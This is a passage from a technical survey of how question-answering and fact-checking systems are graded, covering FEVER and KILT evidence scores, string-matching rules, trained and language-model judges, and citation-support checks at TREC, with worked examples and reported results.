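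An answer of "not enough info" needed no evidence, and the three labels were equally common in the test, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 33.33 percent. Nine of the 24 entries, including the organisers' baseline, scored less than that.

### KILT: the right pages, ranked first

*KILT* (Knowledge Intensive Language Tasks; Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) applied the same principle to eleven existing datasets, including FEVER and several sets of questions. It tied all of them to one copy of Wikipedia from August 2019, with 5.9 million articles. Each article is a record with an identifier, title, list of paragraphs, links, categories and date of last revision. Each question also has a record, which lists the accepted answers and the evidence for each, including the paragraph and character where the evidence starts and ends.

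The older datasets used different versions of Wikipedia, so the researchers had to find each piece of evidence again in the 2019 copy. A program looked for the most similar text on the same page. If the match was poor, the researchers removed the question, which eliminated about 18 percent of test and development questions.

Although the records locate the exact text, the main score checks only pages. It uses a measure called *R-precision*:

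R-precision = r / R

Here R is the number of pages in a set of evidence, and r is the number of those pages among the first R that the system returns. If the record lists several valid sets, the best result counts. The *KILT score* then gives credit for an answer only if R-precision is 1:

KILT score = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [R-precisionᵢ = 1]

N is the number of questions, and sᵢ is the ordinary score for answer i, such as 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

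Suppose a system answers two questions correctly and returns the pages below.

| Question | Pages needed | Pages returned, in order | R-precision | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*? | The Eagle Has Landed | The Eagle Has Landed; Jack Higgins | 1/1 = 1 | 1 |
| Did the Rodney King riots take place in the most populous US county? | Los Angeles riots; Los Angeles County | Los Angeles riots; Rodney King; Los Angeles County | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0 |

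The system scores 100 percent on its answers but only 50 percent on KILT, because for the second question it found both pages but ranked one of them third, outside the first two places. FEVER's rule ignores order, so the second answer would earn credit under that rule if the system had returned the right sentence from each page.

The table below compares ordinary scores with KILT scores for several systems. BART is a language model that answers from what it learned in training. DPR is a search component, and RAG combines the two and trains them together. BERT + DPR uses BERT, a different language model, to check claims against the text DPR retrieves.

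| Dataset | System | Answer score | KILT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | BART | 78.93 | 0 |
| FEVER | BART + DPR | 86.74 | 47.68 |
| FEVER | RAG | 86.31 | 53.45 |
| FEVER | BERT + DPR | 69.68 | 58.58 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | RAG | 44.39 | 32.69 |
| HotpotQA (always needs two pages) | RAG | 26.97 | 3.21 |

BART labeled almost four-fifths of the FEVER claims correctly without retrieving any pages, so its KILT score was zero. Among the systems that retrieved pages, BERT + DPR had the lowest answer score on FEVER but the highest KILT score. It reordered its pages by how strongly they supported its label, which probably explains the difference in rank.

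### What joint scoring gains and costs

BART's result is a good reason to make credit depend on evidence. A system can often guess a label from the wording of a claim or from memory, and label accuracy alone does not distinguish these guesses from answers the system looked up. A stored record also lets a program check any new system's evidence immediately and at almost no cost.

However, joint scoring shares the weakness of strict matching at TREC, because the score is only as good as the list of evidence.

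Leaving valid evidence off the list causes false misses. Wikipedia often states the same fact in several places, and Petroni and colleagues note that 30 percent of FEVER claims have more than one recorded set of valid evidence. If the annotators had recorded only one set for each of these claims, a system that found another would have lost credit for a well-supported answer.

Thorne and colleagues gave 1 percent of the claims to expert annotators, who searched all of Wikipedia without a suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found only 72 percent of the evidence that the experts found. The gap was widest for easy claims. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films. A system that cited one of those sentences would be right but get no credit if the regular annotators had not listed that sentence.

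The researchers also examined 961 responses from their own system that the scorer had marked as failures. In about 22 percent of them, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed. Some of these responses also had the wrong label, so they were correctly marked as failures. Even so, the 19-point gap between the system's label accuracy and its score when evidence was also required probably overstates how often it lacked good evidence.

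False matches occur when the list includes evidence that does not support the answer. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that became part of KILT, is especially prone to them because Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected its articles automatically and kept those that contained the answer. One question asks which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A sentence that gives only the film's title, year and director contains the answer but does not mention the campaign. If a page with no better evidence than this was on the list, a system that answered correctly and cited it would get full credit.

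To see how common the problem was, Joshi and colleagues asked a person to answer questions using only the stored documents. They estimated that the Wikipedia documents contained adequate evidence for 79.7 percent of the questions, and the web documents for 75.4 percent. For about a fifth of the Wikipedia questions, a response could therefore match the record without adequate evidence. The share of credited responses that were false matches may have been smaller, because a system may be less likely to answer correctly when its documents lack the evidence.

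Human annotators made similar errors. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 FEVER claims themselves, only four had the wrong label. Most of the other faulty records had the right label but not enough evidence.

One cause is that people disagree about how much evidence is enough. The sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer" seems to refute the claim that she is Canadian, but a person can have two nationalities. FEVER's guidelines therefore told annotators to choose "not enough info" unless they found something more explicit. Petroni and colleagues had the same difficulty when they paid crowd workers to look for more evidence for KILT. The workers often disagreed about whether a passage was enough to answer a question, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.3 for Natural Questions and 0.1 for a set of questions that need long explanations. The researchers accepted a passage if at least two of three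 workers approved it, which raised the average number of listed pages for Natural Questions from 1 to 1.57.

Most of the passages the workers saw came from the same search systems that KILT then used as baselines, so a system that searches differently may find good pages that no worker judged. In *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population*, Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues found that TAC's pooled judgments, like TREC's, were biased against new systems.

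Even a complete list would not show that a system had based its answer on the evidence it cited. Petroni and colleagues point out that a different system could supply the pages and that this would be hard to detect. A model could answer from memory and attach a page afterwards, as some TREC systems had found answers on the web and then attached documents to them.

These problems are a reason to publish the answer and evidence scores alongside the joint score, as FEVER and KILT do. The difference between the answer score and the joint score shows how many right answers came without listed evidence. It only approximates the number of unsupported answers, because it includes false misses and leaves out false matches.

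The lists can also grow. Thorne and colleagues recommended that people later judge any evidence that systems return but the record lacks, much as TAC did. After the FEVER contest, volunteers and organisers did this for 618 claims, favouring claims that many systems had failed. They found 308 new sets of evidence, and 87 claims marked "not enough info" for which Wikipedia did have enough. On those 87 claims, systems had been rewarded for finding nothing and penalised for finding the evidence. Chaganty and colleagues proposed paying crowd workers to judge a sample of each new system's responses. This corrects the bias against new systems but brings back some of the cost that stored records had avoided.

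## 2019 to 2024: from string matching to language-model graders

KILT withholds credit when the evidence is wrong, but it also has to check whether the answer matches the record. It does this by comparing strings, as did most tests of question answering at the time. The usual rules came from SQuAD, a 2016 set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They worked acceptably when systems copied short phrases out of a text, but much less well once language models began to answer in sentences.

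### Three ways to compare strings

*Exact match* credits a response only if it is identical to an accepted answer. Before comparing them, the program usually converts both to lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

*Token F1* measures how many words the response and the accepted answer share. It applies the TAC formula, 2PR / (P + R), to words, where P is the share of the response's words that appear in the accepted answer and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the response. If the record lists several answers, the highest F1 counts. Qaviar, the grading program from 2000, measured only R, so adding extra words to a response did not lower its score.

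*Containment* credits a response if an accepted answer appears anywhere inside it.

The table applies all three to a question about which agency a lawyer later ran. The accepted answer is "EPA". The question and the first response come from *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, 2025), and the other two responses are invented.

| Response | Right? | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
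| "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" | Yes | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| "Environmental Protection Agency" | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The Department of Energy, not the EPA" | No | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The first response has four words, one of which is the accepted answer, so P is 1/4, R is 1 and F1 is 0.40. The last has five words once the program drops "the", so P is 1/5 and F1 is 0.33.

Exact match rejects all three responses, including the two correct ones, which are false misses. Containment accepts the first response but also accepts the wrong one, a false match, and it still rejects the second. Containment is riskier for very short answers because, for example, "no" occurs inside "I do not know". Token F1 gives a fraction, so a pass-or-fail verdict requires a cut-off, and no cut-off accepts both correct responses here while rejecting the wrong one.

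A high F1 doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct either. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give an example from SQuAD about classes of computing problems. The accepted answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and the response "P is not equal to NP" has an F1 above 0.8 even though it makes a different claim. Conversely, "0.5–1.4 m" scores zero against "50–140 cm", which is the same range.

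Researchers still grade by such rules. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) count a SQuAD answer as correct if it contains an accepted answer or has an F1 of at least 0.8. This rule would mark "P is not equal to NP" as correct. They use the grades to train a program that predicts whether a model's answer is right, so any grading errors enter its training data.

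### Models trained to recognise equivalent answers

Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 human ratings of system answers to SQuAD questions that exact match had rejected for differing from the reference answer. Each rater saw the question, the passage and both answers, then decided whether the system's answer could replace the reference answer without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading. The test is deliberately one-sided, so a system answer that improves on the reference answer also passes. Raters accepted the system's answer in about 55 percent of cases.

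The team used 9,090 of the rated examples to train *BEM* (BERT matching), a version of the language model BERT. BEM takes the question, the accepted answer and the response, and scores how likely the two answers are to be equivalent. A score above 0.5 normally counts as a match.

BEM takes the question as input because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on it. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what type of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks about schools. In the team's tests, adding the question raised accuracy from 89.3 to 90.7 percent. Adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5 percent, perhaps because few training examples depended on the passage.

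On a separate test set, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM agreed with the raters on 89.7 percent of pairs, compared with 82.9 percent for token F1 with a tuned cut-off. BEM is also less affected by short lists of accepted answers. SQuAD lists an average of three accepted answers per question, and cutting the list to one lowered a leading system's score by 7.7 points under F1 and 4.1 under BEM.

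*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) is a much smaller program. It is built on seven rules adapted mostly from quiz competitions, where judges have long had to decide whether a close answer counts. One rule accepts well-known aliases, for example, and another requires exact dates and numbers.

PEDANTS takes in the same three texts as BEM. It first predicts the kind of question (who, when, where and so on) and the rule that applies. It then combines these predictions with the word overlap and the words themselves to classify the answer as "correct" or "incorrect". Both steps use logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. PEDANTS was trained on BEM's 9,090 examples and on others that GPT-4 generated from a few handwritten samples. GPT-4 also labelled the question types and rules.

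The rules help with cases that F1 cannot separate. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5. The first should pass because it is a familiar alias, but the second is too vague for a question that asks when Biden became president. PEDANTS contains little world knowledge, however. If "cold" and "chilly" did not appear in its training data, it cannot identify them as near-synonyms.

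### Asking a language model for the verdict

A general-purpose language model can judge the same three texts (question, accepted answer and response) without any training on graded examples. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's InstructGPT the three texts and asked whether the response was correct. Later prompts are more detailed. Ho and colleagues define the labels "correct" and "incorrect", show six worked examples and include the source passage. OpenAI's SimpleQA grader adds a third label for questions not attempted.

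A language-model grader can use facts it learned in training. Kamalloo and colleagues cite a question about an earlier name for Beijing, for which the record lists "Peking" and a system answered "Jicheng", which is also correct. The two names share no words, so recognizing that the answer is correct requires some knowledge of Chinese history.

### Right answers missing from the list

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how much such gaps distorted scores. They collected twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Two annotators judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the accepted answers, though they could use a search engine. A third settled disagreements.

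The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the systems according to different graders. EMDR² and DPR search Wikipedia before answering, while InstructGPT answers without searching.

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as grader | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
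| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Exact match largely measured the style of an answer. It put InstructGPT far behind the other systems, although humans found InstructGPT about as accurate as the best of them. InstructGPT tended to answer in long statements, which almost never match a short reference. When examples in the prompt showed it the expected format, its exact-match score nearly tripled, while its accuracy according to humans rose by only four points.

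The distortion also changed how the systems ranked. EMDR² came first under exact match, but humans preferred InstructGPT with examples. Across the twelve systems, the ranking by exact match had a Kendall's tau of only 0.23 with the human ranking. Token F1 reached 0.37, BEM 0.70 and the InstructGPT grader 0.75. TREC's rankings had remained stable when the assessors changed, but exact match penalised some systems' style of answering far more than others'.

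Exact match had rejected 493 answers that the annotators accepted. Half of these had the same meaning as the reference but different wording. Another 21 percent answered questions with several valid answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. Another 15 percent were either more or less detailed than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Most of the remaining rejections were due to ambiguous questions or mistakes in the reference record.

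Better graders removed most of these false misses but introduced false matches. Of the 493 answers, BEM still rejected 217, the InstructGPT grader 149 and GPT-4 137. The annotators also found 47 wrong answers from InstructGPT that contained claims they could not trace to any source. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of them, BEM 18 and GPT-4 nine. This explains why BEM and the InstructGPT grader both ranked InstructGPT higher without examples than with them, while humans did the opposite. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation, although GPT-4's lower error count suggests the problem was already shrinking.

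Answer patterns of the kind NIST distributed did better than exact match. On 444 questions from the 2002 contest, grading with patterns ranked seven recent systems in the same order as human grading did, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT. The patterns understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, while exact match understated it by about 24 points on the Google questions.

The EVOUNA dataset (2023), by Wang and colleagues, supplied more model answers with human verdicts for testing graders. According to Li, Mondal and colleagues, Wang's team found that GPT-3.5 over-generalised as a grader in ways that humans typically avoid, and that some measures based on BERT were no better than string matching.

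### Thirteen judges on TriviaQA

By 2024 researchers were using many different language models as judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared eleven language-model judges with two string-matching methods, exact match and containment. All thirteen graded nine models' answers to 400 questions from TriviaQA. The team chose trivia because people rarely disagree about the answers, so most disagreements between a judge and people would be errors by the judge.

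The team measured agreement with *Scott's pi*, which works like Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two graders' combined label rates. Individual annotators averaged 96 out of 100 against the majority vote of the three annotators. This average is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Meta's Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B both scored 88, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 87. The other judges scored much lower, with Mistral 7B at 66, containment at 64 and exact match at about 32.

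Even the three best judges sometimes gave a model a score up to 5 points away from the human score. Some judges agreed with humans on more than 90 percent of a model's answers, yet their scores for that model were off by more than 10 points.

Containment nevertheless ranked the nine models almost exactly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's as a grader. Exact match had ranked systems badly on the Google questions, but containment accepts a right answer that appears within a sentence. The nine models also varied widely in ability, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, which probably made them easier to rank.

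The best judges had the most trouble with incomplete answers. One question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98 percent of answers with errors like naming James I, who does not belong on the list, but only 34 percent of incomplete answers such as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth". Llama-3 70B rejected 23 percent of incomplete answers. Li, Mondal and colleagues saw GPT-4 make the same kind of error when it accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018". The judge in *Beyond Case Law*, however, was too strict.

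Thakur and colleagues tested the judges on fake responses that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted many of them. Several judges also rejected some responses that repeated an accepted answer word for word, which exact match would have marked correct.

### Rules and judges compared in 2025 and 2026

Ho and colleagues returned to questions about a supplied passage, the setting for which exact match and F1 were designed. Eight models answered questions from four datasets, and annotators judged 1,288 of the answers. The average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5. For the three language-model judges, it was 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers had first dropped 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the accepted answer was wrong, so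 these figures are for grading against correct records.

Scores still depended heavily on the choice of judge. On one dataset, an early version of Mistral 7B scored 1.2 percent by exact match. When a language model regraded the answers that exact match had rejected, the score rose to 58 percent with Qwen as the judge, 66 percent with Mistral and 81 percent with Llama. Almost any judge would have given a more accurate score than exact match, but readers can learn little from a published score unless they know which judge was used.

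Two audits from 2026 compared judges with rules. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models on mathematics from South Korea's college entrance exam and used GPT-5 as the judge. To check GPT-5's grading, they wrote rules that extract the final answer from a response and compare it with the record. The rules found an answer in 70,431 of 95,072 responses to questions with whole-number answers.

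The rules and GPT-5 agreed on 99.31 percent of those responses. GPT-5 accepted 351 responses that the rules rejected, and rejected 132 that the rules accepted. Only 20 of these disagreements came from the 44,982 responses that put the answer in a box or consisted only of the answer. The other 463 came from responses where the rules had to pick out the answer from the numbers in a longer text. Park and colleagues found that the rules typically took a number from the middle of the working, while GPT-5 used the stated result, so the rules were probably wrong in most of these cases.

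*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, whose parser rejected right answers over a source marker, includes a similar audit from November 2026. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, relabelled 1,770 outcomes that strict string rules had already labelled as correct, repeating a wrong answer suggested earlier, or anything else. The model and the rules agreed on 96.6 percent of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.94, and on 98.2 percent of the 1,515 outcomes where the rules could find an answer. Most disagreements came from formatting, such as an answer line in bold type that the rules could not read.

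Strict rules in that study also marked some correct numbers wrong because they included units. An AI review of twelve responses marked wrong found that six gave the right number with a description, such as "115 students" where the record had "115".

Neither audit had people check the verdicts. Agreement between rules and a judge is reassuring because they work differently, but both will accept a wrong answer if the record contains the same mistake. Both audits also covered answers that are easy to compare. Park and colleagues could not run their rules on the 112 questions whose answers were not whole numbers, which were the questions where they most needed a language model.

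### What to leave to rules

Rules are enough for grading when the right answer has one short form and the response marks it clearly. A year, a whole number or a multiple-choice letter usually qualifies, provided the model being graded follows the requested format. Grading requires a language model when the right answer is a name with many variants, a description or a list, or when the response gives the answer in the middle of longer text.

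Most benchmarks contain both kinds of response, so many projects run exact match first and send only the unmatched answers to a language model. Ho and colleagues recommend this order. It saves time and money. Li, Mondal and colleagues graded 10,000 answers by exact match in three seconds at no cost, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. It also avoids the errors that some judges make on verbatim matches.

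How much exact match saves depends on how the tested model phrases its answers. In the sample from Kamalloo and colleagues, exact match would have settled about half of EMDR²'s answers but only an eighth of those from InstructGPT prompted without examples.

This order needs a first rule that seldom credits a wrong answer. Exact match meets that requirement, but containment does not, because when the reference answer is "EPA" it would accept "The Department of Energy, not the EPA" without further checking.

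Rules are sometimes enough to reject an answer too. A bare whole number that differs from the record is almost certainly wrong, as the near-perfect agreement on such responses in *KCSAT-ML* suggests. A mismatch between phrases is much weaker evidence of an error. Bulian's raters accepted more than half of the answers that had failed exact match, so a text answer that fails it still needs a reader.

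## From 2021: does the cited passage support the claim?

Comparing an answer with the record, by rules or by language model, does not test the sources a response cites. By the early 2020s, language models were writing whole paragraphs with a citation after most sentences. FEVER's method did not suit these answers because nobody can list in advance every passage that might support every sentence a model could write. Graders began to compare each claim directly with the passage cited for it. This check needs only the response and the passage, so graders can accept good evidence that no record lists, but it does not test whether the source is the right one.

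### The steps of a support check

1. Split the response into units, either whole sentences or smaller claims.
2. Pair each unit with the passages cited for it.
3. Compare the unit with the passage, without using outside knowledge.
4. Assign a label, usually full, partial or no support.
5. Combine the labels into a score for the response.

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) give an example of each label in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. In this contest, systems search a web collection and write a cited answer of up to 400 words. A web page on the history of sport fully supports a sentence listing athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business among the ways sport affects society. It does not support a sentence about COVID-19 disrupting training. It partially supports a sentence claiming that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates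 and that racial inequality remains a concern. The page mentions Robinson's entry into baseball and soccer's continuing struggle with racism, but not everything in the sentence.

Splitting a cited sentence into smaller claims can show which part lacks evidence, which a label of partial support does not. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reading tool for cited answers about scientific papers. The tool uses GPT-5.1 to split each cited sentence into claims that a reader can check one at a time. It also marks second-hand evidence, meaning excerpts that only cite another paper for support. In a preliminary check, the model was largely accurate at separating supporting from contradicting excerpts, but less reliable at separating direct from second-hand evidence.

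Splitting a response into claims can introduce errors. Suppose a response states that New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019, all in Atlantic City. A careless split drops the date and produces "New Jersey has nine casinos", and the judge then marks down a claim the response never made.

Pairing claims with passages is difficult when a sentence has several citations. Two passages may support a sentence together even if neither does alone, and a judge that reads them separately will label each as partial support. Schemes also differ on whether to count support that the response did not cite. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, count a claim only if one of the supplied documents supports it and the response cites that document, so a true claim that cites the wrong document gets no credit. Their judge, a committee of three language models, had a Cohen's kappa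 of 0.78 with human reviewers on this measure.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Two scores combine the labels. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0.

Citation precision = total support ÷ number of citations

Citation recall = total support ÷ number of sentences

The answer below is invented, and each sentence has at most one citation.

| Sentence | Cited passage | Support |
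|---|---|---|
| Vesuvius destroyed Pompeii and Herculaneum in AD 79. | An article that dates the destruction of Pompeii to AD 79 but omits Herculaneum | 0.5 |
| The volcano last erupted in 1944. | An article that gives 1944 as the latest eruption | 1 |
| Millions of people live nearby. | None | 0 |

The total support is 1.5. There are two citations, so precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75. There are three sentences, so recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

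Precision falls when a response adds citations that do not support its sentences, and recall falls when it leaves sentences without support. If only one of these scores were published, systems could game it. For example, a response with one well-cited sentence and nine uncited ones has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1. Neither score measures whether the response answers the question or whether its sources are correct.

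### People and GPT-4o as judges at TREC

In 2021 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed the standard *attributable to identified sources*, under which a grader checks whether a named source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. TREC's assessors had followed a similar principle since 2000, but the new standard applied to any text a language model might write. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues, scored long answers for both correctness and citation quality. It automated the support check with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. That year Nelson Liu and colleagues had crowd workers measure citation precision and recall for commercial AI search engines.

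It was still unclear whether a language model could replace a person in judging support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on 45 sets of system answers to 36 questions. The prompt suggested that GPT-4o test each sentence by asking whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of it.

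Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, far more than the assessors could read, so both the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first. Precision and recall were therefore identical for any answer with a citation in every sentence.

For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. They chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56 percent of 6,742 sentences. The table shows how often each label was used.

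| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

These shares imply a kappa of only about 0.33. GPT-4o was the more lenient judge, most notably in choosing "partial" where the assessor chose "none", which happened for 15 percent of all sentences. For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Some of that rise may have come from assessors deferring to the label rather than judging better, and the questions were also different.

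Low agreement does not show which judge is wrong. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues asked another person to label 537 of the disputed sentences afresh. Among those from the first 22 questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51 percent, agreed with the original assessor on 31 percent, and chose a different label from both on the remaining 18 percent.

The assessors' mistakes were often lapses of attention. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages. Assessors also sometimes approved a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o tended to overlook the end of a sentence or to give partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

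This second look gives some reason to trust GPT-4o over a hurried assessor, but it depends on one person's judgment of the hardest cases. The researchers also had Llama-3.1 405B label the disputed sentences. On those from the first 22 questions, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. A second model is a poor substitute for a second person, though, because language models may share the same leniency.

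The two sets of labels produced fairly similar rankings of the competing systems, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. This is lower than the 0.93 to 0.96 found between human assessors in the early question-answering contests, although the tasks differ. The 2025 contest kept the same labels and formulas and used an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, alongside the assessors.

### Why a relevant passage may not be enough

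GPT-4o's tendency to give credit for a shared theme is one form of a wider problem. A response can cite a real source on the right subject and still claim more than the source establishes. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) divides such exaggerations into five kinds.

| Kind | What the source establishes | What the response claims |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a raised risk of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child | Sodium valproate causes the raised risk |
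| Modality (degree of certainty) | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | In children with prolonged convulsive seizures, levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin | The same holds for patients of any age |
| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It has nine casinos now |
| Number | One Ebola case typically infects 1.5 to 2.0 others | One case infects 2.0 others |

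The claims in the right-hand column may be true. For example, New Jersey may still have nine casinos, but an article from 2019 cannot show that it does. A correct answer with such a citation is labeled weak here.

To test whether judges notice the difference, Wang and colleagues built 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one stays within the evidence and the other exceeds it in one of the five ways. Two annotators independently reviewed every candidate pair, agreeing on which to accept with a kappa of 0.78, and the team then settled their disagreements.

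The judge scores each claim separately, and it fails the pair unless the faithful claim gets the higher score:

failure rate = pairs where score(exaggerated) ≥ score(faithful) ÷ all pairs

A judge therefore fails if it labels both casino claims "fully supported" or rejects both, because either way it has missed the difference between them.

The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. They failed 47.2 percent of the time when the prompt asked only whether the passage supported the claim, and 24.5 percent when it asked whether the passage justified the claim at its full strength. Listing the five kinds of exaggeration did not change that rate further. With a control prompt that told the judges to consider irrelevant qualities, such as fluency and citation placement, they failed 50.9 percent of the time. The improvement therefore came from asking about strength, not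 just from more detailed instructions.

The judges caught exaggerated relations most easily, probably because a change from "associated with" to "causes" is visible in the wording. They had more trouble with numbers, dates and degrees of certainty. A simple program that looked for dropped qualifiers such as "may" failed on 23.2 percent of pairs, slightly less often than the judges did with the better prompt. However, the program was designed around the same five kinds, and it still failed on 43.6 percent of the pairs about time.

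The researchers chose passages where exaggeration was easy to construct, so these figures do not estimate how often judges err on ordinary responses. The failures are also not all lenient errors. Each claim scored either 0 or 1, and with the better prompt the average gap between the two scores was 0.754, so almost every remaining failure must have been a tie or an unusable reply. A tie can mean that the judge accepted both claims or rejected both.

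### When the evidence points both ways

A single label of support or no support also works badly when sources disagree. Mishra and colleagues distinguish five situations: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research results, outdated information, and misinformation. Each calls for a different response, such as a balanced summary or a firm correction, so their judge grades the response against the policy for that situation.

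Fact-checking benchmarks handle disagreement with a separate label. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, has the labels "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether language models use the last label when it applies. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The stored evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The benchmark's label is "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

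Xu gave four newer models 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting, along with the evidence its annotators had collected. The models did not have to search, so they could not have missed opposing evidence by failing to find it. In a second version of the test, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then was given that list and asked for a verdict. The last column counts the verdicts in which a model took one side despite having listed evidence for the other.

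| Judge | Took a side | Took a side after listing the evidence | Had listed opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had written down the opposing evidence in about two-thirds of the cases where they took a side, so most of these errors did not come from missing the conflict. A separate test, which asked both models in a new conversation only whether the evidence pointed both ways, supports this. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had originally taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45.

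Listing the evidence first reduced the errors for three of the four models, but part of GPT-5.6 Terra's gain came from choosing the "conflicting" label more often overall. The model took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also labeled 11 more claims "conflicting" when their evidence pointed only one way. The gpt-oss-120b model improved without such an increase.

The wording of the instructions mattered more. The original prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail, gave three examples of it and told the model not to reduce mixed evidence to "refuted". When Xu replaced this with a brief definition of each label, the four models labelled 59 to 64 percent of the conflicting claims as either supported or refuted. Even with the detailed prompt, they did the same for 9 to 29 percent of the claims with insufficient evidence. By the benchmark's standard, then, the models give definite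 verdicts too often in general, not only when the evidence conflicts.

That standard is itself uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims under written rules, they chose the same label for only 10. One kept the "conflicting" label for three claims and the other for two, with no claim in common. Many readers would probably call the face-mask claim refuted, as the models did. Xu therefore treats the error rates as rates of disagreement with the benchmark and does not estimate how many of the disagreements are real mistakes.

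### Whose standard of proof?

Judges can also withhold a verdict where human annotators gave one. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a harder successor to FEVER, in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. Their judge was Qwen 3.5, a small model with 9 billion parameters. With one standard search over a small store of the annotators' evidence, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had labeled supported or refuted. For 33 of these, the judge had all the evidence the annotators recorded.

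The judge caused 15 of the 33 errors. The other 18 came from a program that checked the judge's reply and replaced any verdict that broke its rules. One rule required proof of who said what whenever a claim contained a reporting verb. The program blocked the verdict on a claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook the noun "states" for a verb. In five other cases, the judge's reasoning concluded "refuted" but it entered "supported" in the verdict field, and the program withheld a verdict because the two contradicted each other. Anyone who recorded only the final labels would have attributed all 33 errors to the judge.

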